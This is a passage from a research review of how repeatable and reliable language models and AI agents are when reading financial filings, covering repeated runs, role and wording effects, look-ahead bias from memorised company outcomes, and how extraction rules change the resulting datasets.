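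| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | 10-K questions | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 40–70 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that consistency falls as models get larger, and they recommend models with 7–8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) for regulated work. The gap in consistency between the two small models and GPT-OSS-120B is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that size causes it is weak.

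With only 16 runs, each rate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score goes down to 80.6%, and the interval for Llama's 75% goes up to 91.3%, so Llama may not differ from the small models. On database queries, GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent at a temperature of 0.2 (31%) than at zero (12.5%). Extra randomness shouldn't make a model more consistent, so this result suggests that the rates are noisy.

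The models also differ in more than size. They come from five developers, and GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, the type most sensitive to small rounding differences. Qwen2.5 ran locally through Ollama, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian acknowledges a similar problem with a later set of experiments, where the model, prompts, software and provider settings all varied together, so their effects couldn't be separated. That study included GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, running locally at a temperature of zero. It made the same decision in all eight runs for only 86% of compliance cases, compared with 100% for Qwen2.5.

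Other tests are more direct evidence against size as the cause. Qwen3-8B, about as small as the two models with perfect scores, produced up to 18 different outputs in LMSYS's trials until the testers turned on deterministic mode. vLLM lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models that have passed its tests for repeatable output, along with the DeepSeek-V3 models, which are several times larger. If the same model can be inconsistent on one server and repeatable on another, the serving software is a better explanation than model size.

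The exact-match rate also makes the result look worse, because a model that writes longer or more varied sentences will produce fewer exact matches even if the facts stay the same. The published comparison of the five models uses exact matches, so it doesn't show how often GPT-OSS-120B changed a figure or a source.

Khatchadourian and Franco both work for IBM, which developed Granite and runs the cloud service. They published their code, so others can check the result, but their recommendation favours their employer's model and needs an independent test. A firm choosing a model would do better to run its own questions 20 or 30 times on its own system than to rely on the model's size.

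### Repeated runs of current agents

Tests from 2026 cover much newer models, mostly working as agents. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, July 2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 handle each of 100 invented cases three times. Half of the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. The agents had to choose one of three decisions, such as "dismiss", "investigate" or "escalate".

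On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case. Even an agent that chose at random among three decisions would score about 63%. The steps behind the decisions varied much more. On average, 52% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 45% of Claude Sonnet 5's followed the most common path, meaning they used the same tools in the same order with the same inputs and results.

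Some of these differences are trivial, such as a reworded note to a supervisor, but others change which evidence the model finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier examples of a missing share identifier in each of three runs. In one run its search term found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. The model escalated the case in all three runs, so a user who saw only the decision wouldn't know that one run had missed the record.

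Liu's study came closer to investment research, although it used simulated share returns, not filings. Agents looked for a way to forecast returns and then gave a verdict on whether their forecast would beat the historical average. Each agent analysed 20 sets of data with no pattern and 20 with a weak one, three times each:

| Agent | All three verdicts matched, no pattern | All three verdicts matched, weak pattern |
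|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% |

With 20 datasets in each column, the differences between the first three agents could easily be due to chance. But even these recent models reached conflicting conclusions about the same data in 15–30% of cases.

Retrieval seems to be a major source of variation. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that answers questions about product documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether it found the right page. In an average run, it found the page for 61.5% of the questions. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9%, in only some for 18.5% and in none for 30.6%.

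For most questions, the agent either found the page on all ten runs or missed it on all ten, so the average of 61.5% is a poor guide to any one question. Rerunning could make a difference only for the other 18.5% of questions. If the agent had had a 61.5% chance of finding the page on each run of every question, it would have found it all ten times for fewer than 1% of them.

A model compared pairs of answers to the same question and judged about a quarter of the pairs not equivalent. Gupta and colleagues then looked for the first step where the two runs differed. In 43.9% of these pairs, that step was the search, and the agent had often started with a different number of searches. In another 18%, the searches and other steps matched but the answers differed, and 185 of these pairs contained directly contradictory facts. Fixing the number of searches in advance might help, but the researchers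 haven't tested this.

*TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well models organise research papers, also suggests that retrieval makes results vary. Scores barely changed over three runs when every model received the same papers, but changed more when the models had to find the papers themselves. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports the most extreme result. It gave a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times, and a typical pair of the resulting reports had almost no sources in common. The Jaccard similarity for such a pair was just over 0.01 for the web addresses cited and about 0.12 for the organisations and other names mentioned.

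An agent that must answer from one 10-K has far fewer sources to choose from, so its answers should vary less. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking a current model the same questions about complete filings dozens of times.

### Averaging, voting and stable mistakes

Users can reduce random variation by combining several runs, taking the most common answer for labels and the average for estimates. The error in an estimate has a stable part, which is the same on every run, and a random part, which changes. Averaging divides the random part by roughly the square root of the number of runs, so four runs cut it by about half, but averaging does not reduce the stable part.

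Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs gave most of the benefit. Averaging over five runs cut the typical difference in summary length from 8.5% to about 3%. In the central bank task, for sentences on which GPT-4o-mini's runs had disagreed, 82% of single runs gave the sentence's most common label, compared with 91% of votes among several runs.

These gains are somewhat exaggerated because the combinations all drew on the same 50 outputs. Two combinations of 20 outputs would share about eight, which makes them look more alike than combinations of new outputs would. Combinations of three to five outputs overlap little, so the practical advice still holds.

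Voting makes answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is independent:

| Chance that one run is right | Vote of three runs | Vote of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Wang and Wang found both effects when they compared votes with experts' labels. They looked only at news sentences on which a model's runs had disagreed, and used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. They suggest that the older model's decision boundaries may have been too rigid. A simpler explanation is that its most common answer to these sentences was usually wrong, so voting produced more errors.

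Neither voting nor averaging would correct the stable mistake in the earlier Harrow example, where all ten runs gave $412.6 million. Averaging can also create a new mistake when the answer is a figure from a filing. If three runs correctly give $450.0 million and two give $412.6 million, a vote gives the right answer, but the average is $435.0 million, which doesn't appear anywhere in the filing. Averaging makes sense for forecasts and probabilities, where a value in between is meaningful.

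Repetition can also show when an answer needs checking. If five runs give two different figures, either at least one is wrong or the question is ambiguous, so a person should check the filing. Repeating questions can be expensive with the best agents. Vals AI recorded a cost of $4.83 per question for Claude Fable 5.2, so five runs would cost about $24. An analyst might reserve repeat runs for the few figures that could change a decision.

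### Choosing which run to report

Because results vary between runs, a researcher could also run a model many times and publish only the results that support a hypothesis. Wang and Wang call this "G-hacking", after generative AI and "p-hacking", which means trying many statistical analyses and reporting only the favourable ones. They consider the risk low for most tasks in finance and accounting.

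Their main evidence is a simulation of 10 million statistical analyses that used the length of model-written summaries as a variable. Switching from one run to another changed the conclusion about statistical significance in only 2.65% of cases. But the simulation chose its runs at random, which a dishonest researcher wouldn't do. Each analysis also covered many companies, so random differences between summaries tended to cancel out, which wouldn't happen in a study of a single company.

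The risk looks greater when an agent does the whole analysis. In Liu's tests on data with no pattern, Claude Opus 5.5 gave conflicting answers on four of the 20 datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol on three and GPT-6.1 Terra on six. For each of those datasets, someone who ran the agent three times could have reported a false discovery.

Cui and Alexander found something similar when they had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, analyse records of public appointments in a Canadian province. They made ten attempts with each combination of model, temperature and prompting method. Most of the completed analyses found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the rate of reappointment, but a few could have led a reader to conclude otherwise. The differences came largely from small choices in preparing the data, such as how to sort the records and what to do with missing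 values. Such choices rarely appear in published results, so a reader who sees one run cannot tell how unusual it was.

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and considering the full range of results. Researchers could make selective reporting even harder by setting the number of runs in advance and publishing every output.

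## Changing the wording, the role or the company's name

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same, but in practice the input rarely stays the same. Two analysts will word the same question differently. One firm may set up its assistant as a cautious credit analyst and another as a growth investor, and a researcher may remove the company's name before the model reads the filing. An invariance test checks whether such a change alters an answer that should depend only on the filing.

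### Separating an effect from noise

The test changes one thing that shouldn't matter and keeps the filing, model and settings fixed. However, answers may also change by chance.

Suppose an analyst asks for Harrow Pumps' total long-term debt ten times in each of two wordings. The first wording produces the correct $450.0 million nine times, and the second produces it five times. At those rates, asking once in each wording would give one right answer and one wrong answer 50% of the time. Asking twice in the second wording would also give one of each 50% of the time, so a single mismatched pair is very weak evidence that the wording matters.

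The useful comparison is between the two success rates, 90% and 50%. With ten runs of each wording, this gap is inconclusive, because a gap at least as large would appear about one time in seven if the wording made no difference. With 30 runs of each, the same rates would be convincing evidence that the wording matters.

Testers can also use many filings instead of many runs, because averaging over thousands of filings largely cancels out chance differences but not an effect that usually points the same way.

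### When two questions are really the same

A rewording test works only if both versions ask for the same thing. Here is one question about Harrow with two possible rewordings:

| Version | Question | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What percentage of Harrow Pumps' sales in the fiscal year ended 31 January 2026 came from its two largest customers? | – |
| True paraphrase | In the fiscal year that closed on 31 January 2026, how much of Harrow Pumps' sales, in per cent, did its two biggest customers provide? | Yes |
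| False paraphrase | What percentage of Harrow Pumps' 2025 sales came from its major customers? | No |

The last version can have a different right answer from the first, even though it looks like a shorter form of it. "2025" could mean the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 or the one that began a few days later, and "major customers" might include a third customer with 11% of sales. A model that answers 40% to the first two questions and 51% to the last may therefore have read the filing correctly every time. A good way to check a pair of questions is to ask whether any possible filing would give them different right answers.

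Changes of format can be tested in the same way, for example by asking for the figure in a table instead of a sentence. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *The Analyst in the Prompt* that general tests of language models have found that both formatting and wording can change the output. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) cite a 2024 study by Pelster and Val, which found that ChatGPT's stock recommendations were inconsistent and sensitive to prompt design. None of this work shows how often rewording a question about a filing, without changing its meaning, changes the answer.

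### Three prompts for the same shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compared three ways of asking language models for share recommendations. They work for the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, but the paper gives their own views. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index. A score near 1 meant the share would probably beat the index that month.

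The simplest prompt asked for the scores without specifying a method. The structured prompt listed six factors, such as valuation, growth and recent news, with two measures for each and fixed weights for combining them. In the last approach, a person started with the answers to the structured prompt and pointed out errors over several rounds of conversation.

To measure the results, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk built imaginary portfolios that bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. They also counted how often each system correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index:

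| Average of four systems | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly return above the index | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Correct predictions | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Returns rose sharply, but accuracy barely changed. Each system made 350 predictions per prompt, so the gap of 2.5 percentage points between the first two prompts is about nine predictions. The portfolios used only the ten most extreme scores each month, and a few lucky shares can have a large effect over ten months. With the structured prompt, only Gemini and Perplexity earned returns clearly above the index.

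The structured prompt supplied a method that the simple one lacked, and the corrected version added a person's knowledge. Both changes were meant to produce different answers, so the comparison doesn't test invariance, even if the gains are real. The systems also searched the web for their own data, so they may have worked from different figures each time.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's catalogue of errors includes cases in which a system responded differently to equivalent prompts. In one, a system gave a score of 0.75 and then changed it when prompted again. In another, a system read only a small part of an attached document after one request but processed the whole document after the other. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to report error rates, because these depend heavily on the prompt and the model, so the examples don't establish how often such changes happen.

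The simple prompt also told each system to act as a financial manager. People often assign a role like this to get a more expert answer, and the role can affect what the model concludes.

### Ten readers of one filing

Asaad and colleagues tested the effect of roles using 3,575 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 2013 to 2024. Each company was in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point in that period and contributed at most six filings. Twelve open-weight models read passages from the MD&A, the risk factors and the section on market risks.

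Each model had to give two scores between −1 (bearish) and +1 (bullish). The evidence score was supposed to be a neutral analyst's reading of the passages, and the instructions stated that it must not depend on the user. The personalised score could take the user's situation into account.

The researchers then changed the model's role. The neutral role was a careful financial analyst. The nine others included a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls), a risk manager, a credit analyst and a long-only investor (who buys shares but never bets against them). For each of the nine, the researchers compared the evidence score with the neutral analyst's score for the same filing and averaged the differences.

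A role can affect the score by leading the search software to select different passages or by leading the model to judge the same passages differently. To separate these effects, Asaad and colleagues ran the test twice. In the first version, the search query included the role, and the model received the eight best matches. In the second, the model received the same eight passages for every role, chosen with a neutral query.

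When the role influenced the search, the evidence score rose or fell by 0.20 on average. With identical passages, 69% of the effect remained, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the text.

That 69% is an average of separate percentages for each model and role, so it gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. The average shift itself fell only from 0.20 to about 0.16, which means that about four-fifths of it remained. The results for individual roles are more informative than either figure. These are averages over the twelve models, calculated from the published results for each:

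| Role | Shift when the role influences the search | Shift with identical passages |
|---|---|---|
| Short seller | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Risk manager | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Long-only investor | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| Credit analyst | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Investor with environmental and social goals (ESG) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary private investor | −0.03 | −0.01 |

When the roles were given identical passages, the pessimistic ones still lowered the score almost as much. The optimistic shifts were smaller to begin with, and at least half of each disappeared. A neutral search would therefore do little for a firm whose assistant plays a sceptic, but would help more if the assistant plays a credit analyst.

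The average shift of 0.20 covers only four roles: the short seller, the risk manager, the long-only investor and the ESG investor. Asaad and colleagues chose these four because each had a matching user profile for a later test and showed a clearer effect than the only other role that had one. Across all nine roles, the average shift was about 0.12.

This choice also affects how stable individual models appear. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.02 over the four roles, but as a credit analyst it raised its evidence score by 0.30, more than any other model did. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average shift, 0.40. Larger models weren't always more stable, since GPT-OSS-120B shifted by 0.30 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B by 0.14. The test didn't include the leading commercial models, whose sensitivity to roles may be quite different.

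Random variation is unlikely to explain these averages, because each covers thousands of filings and most models moved in the same direction for the strongest roles. Random variation matters more for individual filings. The gap between the most bullish and the most bearish of the nine roles averaged 0.44 when the passages were identical. Chance variation in the scores would produce some gap even if the roles had no effect, because the gap is measured between the highest and lowest of nine scores. Repeating each role several times on the same filing would show how much of the 0.44 is noise.

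### A short seller reads Coca-Cola

Coca-Cola's 10-Q of October 2023 is an example of such a shift. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it was in a tax dispute that Asaad and colleagues put at $5.6 billion. A reasonable analyst could emphasise either fact. They picked this filing because the gap between the long-only investor and the short seller was the largest in the sample, so it is an extreme case.

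When the role influenced the search, the passage about Coca-Cola's cash ranked second for the long-only investor but ninth for the short seller, just outside the eight passages that the model received. The two evidence scores differed by 1.20.

With identical passages, the long-only investor gave an evidence score of +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. The neutral analyst also gave +0.20 but recommended holding. The remaining gap of 0.50 between the long-only investor and the short seller is 42% of the original 1.20. The paper concludes that interpretation explains most of the disagreement in this case, but by its own figures the choice of passages explains more, at 58%. The general result still holds, because interpretation clearly explains more of the disagreement on average across thousands of filings.

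The neutral score is only a point of comparison, because nobody checked whether +0.20 was the right reading of Coca-Cola's filing. A short seller's sceptical reading might sometimes be more accurate. The model failed by labelling a score as neutral when the score depended on the role.

Roles may matter so much because filings leave a lot of room for interpretation. Asaad and colleagues repeated part of the test on other types of long documents, using one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and roles suited to each type. With identical text, the typical shift was 0.14 for filings and 0.11 for collections of medical trials, but only 0.02 for government reports and 0.01 for court opinions.

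The shift matters less when a user only wants to rank companies, as long as the role stays the same. For eight of the nine roles, shares of companies whose filings scored in the top fifth did better over the following year than shares of those in the bottom fifth. The average gap across all roles and models was about three percentage points. But many of the filings were years old when the models read them, so some of the gap may come from training data that described what happened next.

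### Describing the user instead of assigning a role

The first remedy is to leave the assistant neutral and describe the investor separately. The prompt describes a user who worries about extreme losses and pays close attention to debt and bad news, instead of telling the model that it is a short seller. A chatbot with a memory might store a customer's preferences in a similar way.

With the passages held fixed, this change cut the short seller's effect on the evidence score by 51% to 87%, depending on the model, with a median reduction of 73%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from about 0.20 to 0.05. On the Coca-Cola filing, the evidence scores for a growth investor, a cautious investor and a user with no profile all ended up between +0.10 and +0.20, and every recommendation was to hold.

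Part of the improvement may come from the profile's milder content. The short-seller role instructed the model to distrust management and look for hidden liabilities in the filing, whereas the matching profile only described what the user cares about. Because the two prompts aren't true paraphrases, comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from moving the same words from the role to the profile.

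The other remedy is to ask for the neutral and personalised judgments separately, so that the model has somewhere to put the user's preferences. Asaad and colleagues measured how well this worked with a leakage ratio:

leakage = shift in evidence score / (shift in evidence score + shift in personalised score)

Both shifts are absolute values. If a profile moves the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalised score by 0.20, leakage is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. A value of 0 means the profile did not move the evidence score, and 0.5 means it moved both scores by the same amount.

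Leakage averaged 0.19 but ranged from 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B, so a firm can't assume the method will work with its own model. In a separate analysis of DeepSeek-V3.1, the shift that remained after both remedies was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the prompt when a company is unfamiliar or its filing is less standardised. If so, the problem would be worst for companies that few analysts cover, where investors have the fewest other opinions to compare.

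The effect of the separate scores alone is harder to judge because the main test asked for both scores in every version. The short-seller role had a large effect on the evidence score even though the model could have put the pessimism in the other score. In a smaller check on at most two of the models, the user profile shifted scores only 16–39% as much as the role did, whether the model gave one score or two. Describing the user therefore seems to be a more important remedy than separating the scores.

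A firm can apply both remedies by changing its prompts, and can test them by running the same filings with and without the role it usually assigns the model.

### Remembering a company instead of reading its filing

A company's name shouldn't affect how a model reads its figures, but it may, because the model's training data may include news about the company, later filings and articles explaining why its shares rose or fell. Given the name and the date, the model may recall what happened and produce a forecast that looks like analysis. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. It can occur only for events before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

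*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asked a model whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020, without giving it any document. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". It gave "up" a probability of about 97%, though an honest analyst with no information would have chosen "unknown". Amazon was rapidly adding warehouses and data centres then, and the press covered the expansion widely.

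Such strong recall seems to be rare. The paper used these probabilities to compute a recall score for a large set of earnings calls with Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023. About 96% of the calls from before the cutoff scored below 0.2. The yearly average was highest in 2020, at roughly 0.05, with a second peak in 2008, during the financial crisis. Recall may therefore have little effect on an average over thousands of calls but still seriously distort the results of a test that focuses on famous companies in eventful years.

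A model's general knowledge of a company can also affect its analysis, even when it has not memorised the outcome. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) calls this effect "distraction". For example, a model might interpret a mediocre earnings report from a famous technology company too favourably because most of what it has learned about the company is positive.

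Look-ahead bias makes a model perform better in tests on old data than it will in real use, and it disappears when the model reads a new filing, whereas distraction can help or hurt and affects new filings too. Glasserman and Lin measured the combined effect by comparing trading results based on original news with results based on the same news with names and other identifying details removed.

The effect of roles doesn't seem to come from models recalling the companies. When Asaad and colleagues hid the companies' identities, at least 97% of the effect remained.

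### Trading agents with names shown and hidden

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested recall with much newer models in November 2026. The agents read news headlines, share prices and related market data, not company reports, so the study shows how names affect forecasts but not how they affect the reading of a 10-K.

The agents decided whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements by 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. They made each decision once with the company's name and once without it. To hide the company's identity, Wang replaced its name with an alias, masked people, products and dates, and rescaled share prices so that the model couldn't recognise them. A scan of 4,830 of the anonymised prompts found no remaining names, ticker symbols or dates.

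Wang also tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory by giving it only the ticker symbol and the dates of an announcement and asking it to predict whether the share would do better than the market. It was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of the time for later ones. Always predicting "better" would have been right about 52% of the time over the whole period.

The fall from 59.2% before the cutoff to 53.3% after it could be chance, because only 137 of the announcements came after the cutoff. The 59.2% is better evidence of memory, because it is too high to be luck and the model had no news or prices to analyse. Over all 598 announcements, the model scored 57.9% on the memory test, while no agent that read the headlines and market data scored above 54.5%.

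An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash appears to have made money from the same kind of memory. On announcements from before the model's cutoff, it earned an average of 0.33% per announcement when it saw the company's name and 0.01% when it didn't. On announcements from after the cutoff, it lost an average of 0.26% per announcement when it saw the name. An investor who tested the agent only on older announcements with the names included would have expected a profit but lost money using it after the cutoff.

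The other three models tested on all the announcements showed no such pattern. Their results with and without names never differed by more than 0.07% per announcement. So a model can have useful memories without trading on them, and a small gap between results with and without names doesn't prove that it has no such memories.

Wang ran a second test on 409 days when a share had fallen by at least 3% after bad news. Names again helped, with agents making better purchases in six of eight comparisons, though only one difference was clearly larger than chance. For the agents that reasoned in four steps, this advantage did not shrink after the cutoff. That fits an explanation based on general knowledge better than one based on recall, since knowing what kind of company it is may help an agent judge whether the share will recover.

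The effect of memory was clearer in the four-step Gemini agent's warnings of further falls during the 2020 crash. Given one share that went on to fall another 10% and one that didn't, the agent rated the first as riskier 73% of the time when it saw company names and 57% without them, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each model ran only once, so small differences between models mean little. No agent reliably beat a rule of buying before every announcement, even when it could see company names. The agents' apparent skill was therefore weak, and the clearest part of it depended on seeing company names in the period before the cutoff.

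### The claim that GPT-4 beat analysts

*Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) is the best-known attempt to rule out memory. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether the company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. They removed the company's name, replaced the years with labels such as "t" and "t−1", and put every statement into the same layout. They gave the model no MD&A or other text.

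The full sample had 150,678 sets of annual accounts from 15,401 companies, covering 1968 to 2021. For about 39,500 of these, the researchers could compare the model with professional analysts:

| Forecast | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Analysts, within a month of the results | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 57% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step instructions | 60% |

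The detailed prompt told the model to identify trends, calculate financial ratios and then reach a conclusion, as an analyst would. The claim that GPT-4 beat analysts depends on this prompt, because with the simple prompt the model did slightly worse than they did. A neural network the researchers trained specifically to forecast earnings was also right about 60% of the time on the full sample.

Kim and colleagues checked in several ways whether the model was relying on memory. They asked it to guess the company and year from the anonymous statements, and it couldn't do so reliably. They tested it on 2023 earnings, which came after its training data ended, and reported similar accuracy in that smaller sample. They also found that it wasn't unusually accurate during the financial crisis or the pandemic, when a model that remembered events should have done especially well. If the reported results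 are right, they are strong evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory.

It is now uncertain whether the results are right. The latest draft dates from November 2024, and Nikolaev withdrew the paper from the preprint site arXiv on 20 February 2025. A policy brief based on it, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, now carries an undated notice saying that the brief has been "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request and will probably return once revised.

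The same three researchers also withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), which had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained share-price reactions better than the originals did. They withdrew it in October 2025 because one of them had tried and failed to reproduce key results. That failure doesn't show that the earnings forecasts were wrong or explain why Nikolaev withdrew the forecasting paper, but it is a good reason to wait for an independent replication.

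The earnings paper remains influential. Asaad and colleagues and Wang both cited it in 2026 as ordinary earlier research, and a summary by Kim and colleagues on their business school's website describes the model as better than the median analyst. *Caution Ahead*, a 2025 paper from the same school, is much more sceptical of such results. It reports that language models were extremely poor at numerical reasoning and that look-ahead bias may explain much of their success at prediction. The first criticism may be out of date because models have improved so much since, but the second applies to any test on old data.

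### What hiding names can rule out

Hiding names blocks the most direct way for a model to recall an outcome, which is to connect a company and a date with what happened next. If a forecast is just as good without names, the model probably didn't rely on that connection. This conclusion is weaker if the model can still identify the company, which it may do from a distinctive product, an unusual lawsuit or the exact revenue figure. Wang warns that a model might recognise a famous quarter or crash from market movements alone.

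Text is harder to anonymise than numbers. Kim and colleagues contrasted their check with an earlier one by Sarkar and Vafa, in which a model could make informed guesses about the source of anonymised text. An MD&A describes products, places, acquisitions and competitors, and removing every clue to the company's identity would leave little worth analysing.

This creates the opposite problem, because a disguise can remove information that an honest reader would use. A 5% fall in sales means one thing for a supermarket and another for a maker of mining equipment. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines this trade-off by comparing how GPT-4o-mini scores the sentiment of original and anonymised earnings calls. If the named version produces better forecasts, the advantage may come from memory or from the lost context. Looking separately at events before and after the training cutoff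 helps to tell these apart:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Names help before the cutoff but not after it | The model remembers outcomes |
| Names help about equally before and after | The model uses general knowledge, or the disguise removed useful information |
| Names make no difference | The model doesn't rely on the name, or it recognises the company anyway |

Events after a model's training cutoff are the safest test of forecasting, provided that the model can't search the web for the answer. Few such events exist for a new model. Wang had only 75 announcements that came after the cutoff of every model in the study, too few to detect a small advantage.

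A model can't have memorised what happened after a newly published filing, but it may still repeat last year's figure or an old description of the business. A user can check for this by editing a copy of the filing. For example, if an analyst changes Home Depot's 0.8% growth in comparable sales to 1.8% everywhere in the copy and the model still answers 0.8%, the figure must have come from somewhere other than the copy.

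## Extraction rules and agreement between models

A researcher who studies thousands of filings usually wants a dataset with one row per filing and a 1 or a 0 for each thing of interest, such as whether the company discloses a limit on its debt. Software converts the models' answers into these ones and zeros, and the rules it uses can change a study's conclusion even when the answers stay the same. The best evidence for this comes from two November 2026 papers by A. Orhun Gun of Carnegie Mellon University. One of them also tests the common safeguard of trusting an answer when several models agree on it.

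### How a filing becomes a row of data

The process usually has five steps:

1. Software selects the text, either a whole section such as the risk factors or passages that contain certain keywords.
2. The model receives the text with a prompt that defines what to look for. It returns a list of records, each with a label and a quotation from the filing.
3. Software searches the filing for each quotation (after tidying some of them) and checks that nothing is missing from the record.
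4. A rule determines which answers to keep when some of these checks fail.
5. Software converts the remaining records into a 1 or a 0, depending on which labels count.

Suppose the dataset shows a 0 for debt limits at Harrow Pumps. The company may have no limit, but the same 0 would appear if the software skipped the loan contract containing the limit, the model overlooked it, or a check rejected a correct answer because the quotation ran across a page break.

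Both of Gun's papers use 15,600 10-Ks, filed between 2000 and 2025 by 9,603 companies. Gun drew them from 165,596 eligible filings, taking 200 from each of three size groups every year. Property trusts and companies set up to hold pools of loans were not eligible. Four open-weight models read the filings: two versions of Gemma 4, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, plus Qwen3.6 and Nemotron 3 Super. Gun ran each model once and stored its answers, which made it possible to change a rule and recalculate the data without running the models again.

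### Rejecting good answers along with bad ones

In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) used language models to look for economic shocks in companies' risk-factor sections. These shocks are events that affect a whole industry or economy, such as the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19. For each section, the models returned three lists: the risk factors, the shocks that had affected the company so far, and the shocks it expected. The original software accepted either all three lists or none.

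For Skyworks Solutions, a chipmaker, one model listed one current or past shock and no future shocks, and both lists passed their checks. But four of its 32 risk-factor quotations failed because the original text was split across bullet points, so the software discarded the whole response, including the two lists that had passed.

No model lost more than 12% of the 12,398 available risk-factor sections in this way. But the models failed on different filings, so only 77.6% of the sections had accepted answers from all four. When Gun applied the same checks to each list separately, all four models had accepted answers about current and past shocks for 98.6% of the sections.

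The all-or-nothing rule excluded longer and older sections more often. It kept about 92% of sections with fewer than 10,000 characters but only about three quarters of longer ones, which have more quotations that can fail. It also kept 48% of sections from 2000 and 85% of those from 2025. A researcher who recorded the rejected answers as zeros would therefore see shocks becoming more common over time, partly because the rule rejected fewer answers in later years.

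A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty the missing answers create. If r is the share of filings with accepted answers, q the share of those with a shock, and p the unknown share among the rest, the overall share is:

rq + (1 − r)p

The share among rejected sections, p, must be between 0 and 1, so the overall share must be between rq and rq + (1 − r). Among sections with more than almost no text, the all-or-nothing rule accepted 75.0% (r), and at least one model had recorded a shock in 87.1% of the accepted sections (q). The overall share could therefore be from 65.3% to 90.3%. With separate acceptance, the range was only 86.3% to 87.9%.

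In this case, the all-or-nothing rule had little effect on the overall average. The share of filings with a shock was 87.1% in the smaller sample and 87.7% in the larger one. The difference was greater for filings from 2009, most of which covered the crisis year of 2008. Accepting each answer separately raised their share from 79.5% to 83.5%. Regression results changed little, so the main benefit of keeping answers that the rule would have discarded was that the researcher no longer had to guess what they contained.

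### Choosing the sections and labels that count

Two other rules had much larger effects. Gun used the 8,987 filings for which all four models had completed the business section, the risk factors and the MD&A. The first rule determined whether a shock had to appear in the risk factors to count or could appear in any of the three sections. The second determined which labels counted. The models could choose from 42 named events or use a catch-all label for any other economic shock.

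These are the results for the smaller Gemma model:

| What counts | Filings flagged for a shock | Difference in debt trouble (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors, named events only | 33.7% | −2.96 |
| Three sections, named events only | 45.6% | −2.06 |
| Risk factors, all labels | 69.0% | +0.02 |
| Three sections, all labels | 89.4% | +5.28 |

The last column shows how much more often flagged filings had signs of debt trouble than unflagged ones, estimated with a regression that adjusts for the length of the risk factors, the year and the industry. A filing counted as having these signs if at least two of the four models found something like a broken loan condition or a lender's waiver.

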